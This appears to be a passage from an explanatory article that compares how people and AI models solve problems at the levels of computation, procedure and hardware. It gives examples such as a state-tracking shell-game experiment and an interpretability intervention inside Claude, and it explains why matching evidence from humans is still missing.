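| What the system computes | With the same instructions, practice and time, people and models give different answers, and adding the missing feature closes the gap | Carrying a state forward removed nearly all of one model's errors in long shell games |
| Its procedure | People and models use different intermediate results, or use them in a different order, even when their answers agree | Replacing "spider" with "ant" inside Claude changed its answer to match |
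| Its hardware | A procedure that works on one system is impossible, or much slower or less reliable, on the other | Carrying a state at every token makes a transformer's training far slower |

The examples are partial because none of them includes matching evidence from people. The shell-game experiment shows that the missing feature caused that model's failures, but to compare the model with people, the researchers would also have to test people on the same videos. To study a model's procedure, researchers can replace a single idea inside it and watch the answer change, but they can't yet do this in a person. They have to infer human procedures from errors, delays and brain recordings, which several procedures can often explain.
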